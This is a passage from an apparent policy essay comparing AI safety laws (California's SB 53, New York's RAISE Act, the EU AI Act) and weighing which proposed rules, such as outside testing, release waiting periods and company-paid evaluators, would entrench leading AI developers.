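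New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates a state office to oversee them. The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations and no exemption based on revenue, so it covers smaller developers too. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

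A year after OpenAI took persuasion out of its voluntary framework, binding law led the company to address the risk again. The EU's code of practice for these models treats harmful manipulation as a serious risk, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes it.

Williams and Freund note that safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a basis for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Amodei can fairly call this a success for the "race to the top". It also means the first laws mostly require what the largest developers were already doing.

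### Which rules would entrench the leading companies

| Rule | Who would bear most of the burden | When it would protect the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety policies and reporting incidents | Large developers, if the law exempts small ones | If it replaced stricter state laws |
| Outside testing before release | Developers with little money and only one model to sell | If small companies had to wait months for a tester |
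| Evaluators inside companies | The largest developers, which have the most unreleased work | If companies could choose, pay and dismiss the evaluators |
| A wait before using a new model to build the next | Whichever company is ahead | If followers had to wait just as long |
| A duty to be able to withdraw a released model | Developers of open-weight models, whatever their size | In nearly every case |

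The waiting period is the hardest part of Amodei's plan to explain as regulatory capture. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed models on public sale, so a wait of up to 90 days that applied only to the leading companies could erase much of their lead. They would keep some of it, because they could still sell the new model and do research with older ones.

Sacks's criticism is strongest when applied to outside testing. Anthropic can keep selling its older models while an agency examines a new one, but a start-up with a single product might run out of money. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by exempting weaker models, as Amodei wants, paying for smaller companies' tests, and setting a deadline for the agency to decide. If Anthropic opposed such changes, that would be good evidence for Sacks's criticism.

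It also matters who pays the testers. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay some of their models' outside testers, and that almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Hassabis's industry-funded watchdog would have a similar weakness. A fixed levy would be safer than fees that a company could withhold after an unwelcome result.

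Amodei's inside evaluators could become the informed outsiders that King and Lenox thought self-regulation needed, but only if they could report to someone with the power to act. The nuclear industry's inspectors had a regulator that could close a plant. Without such a regulator, AI evaluators could tell the public that a company had broken its promise, but the company would still decide what to do about it.
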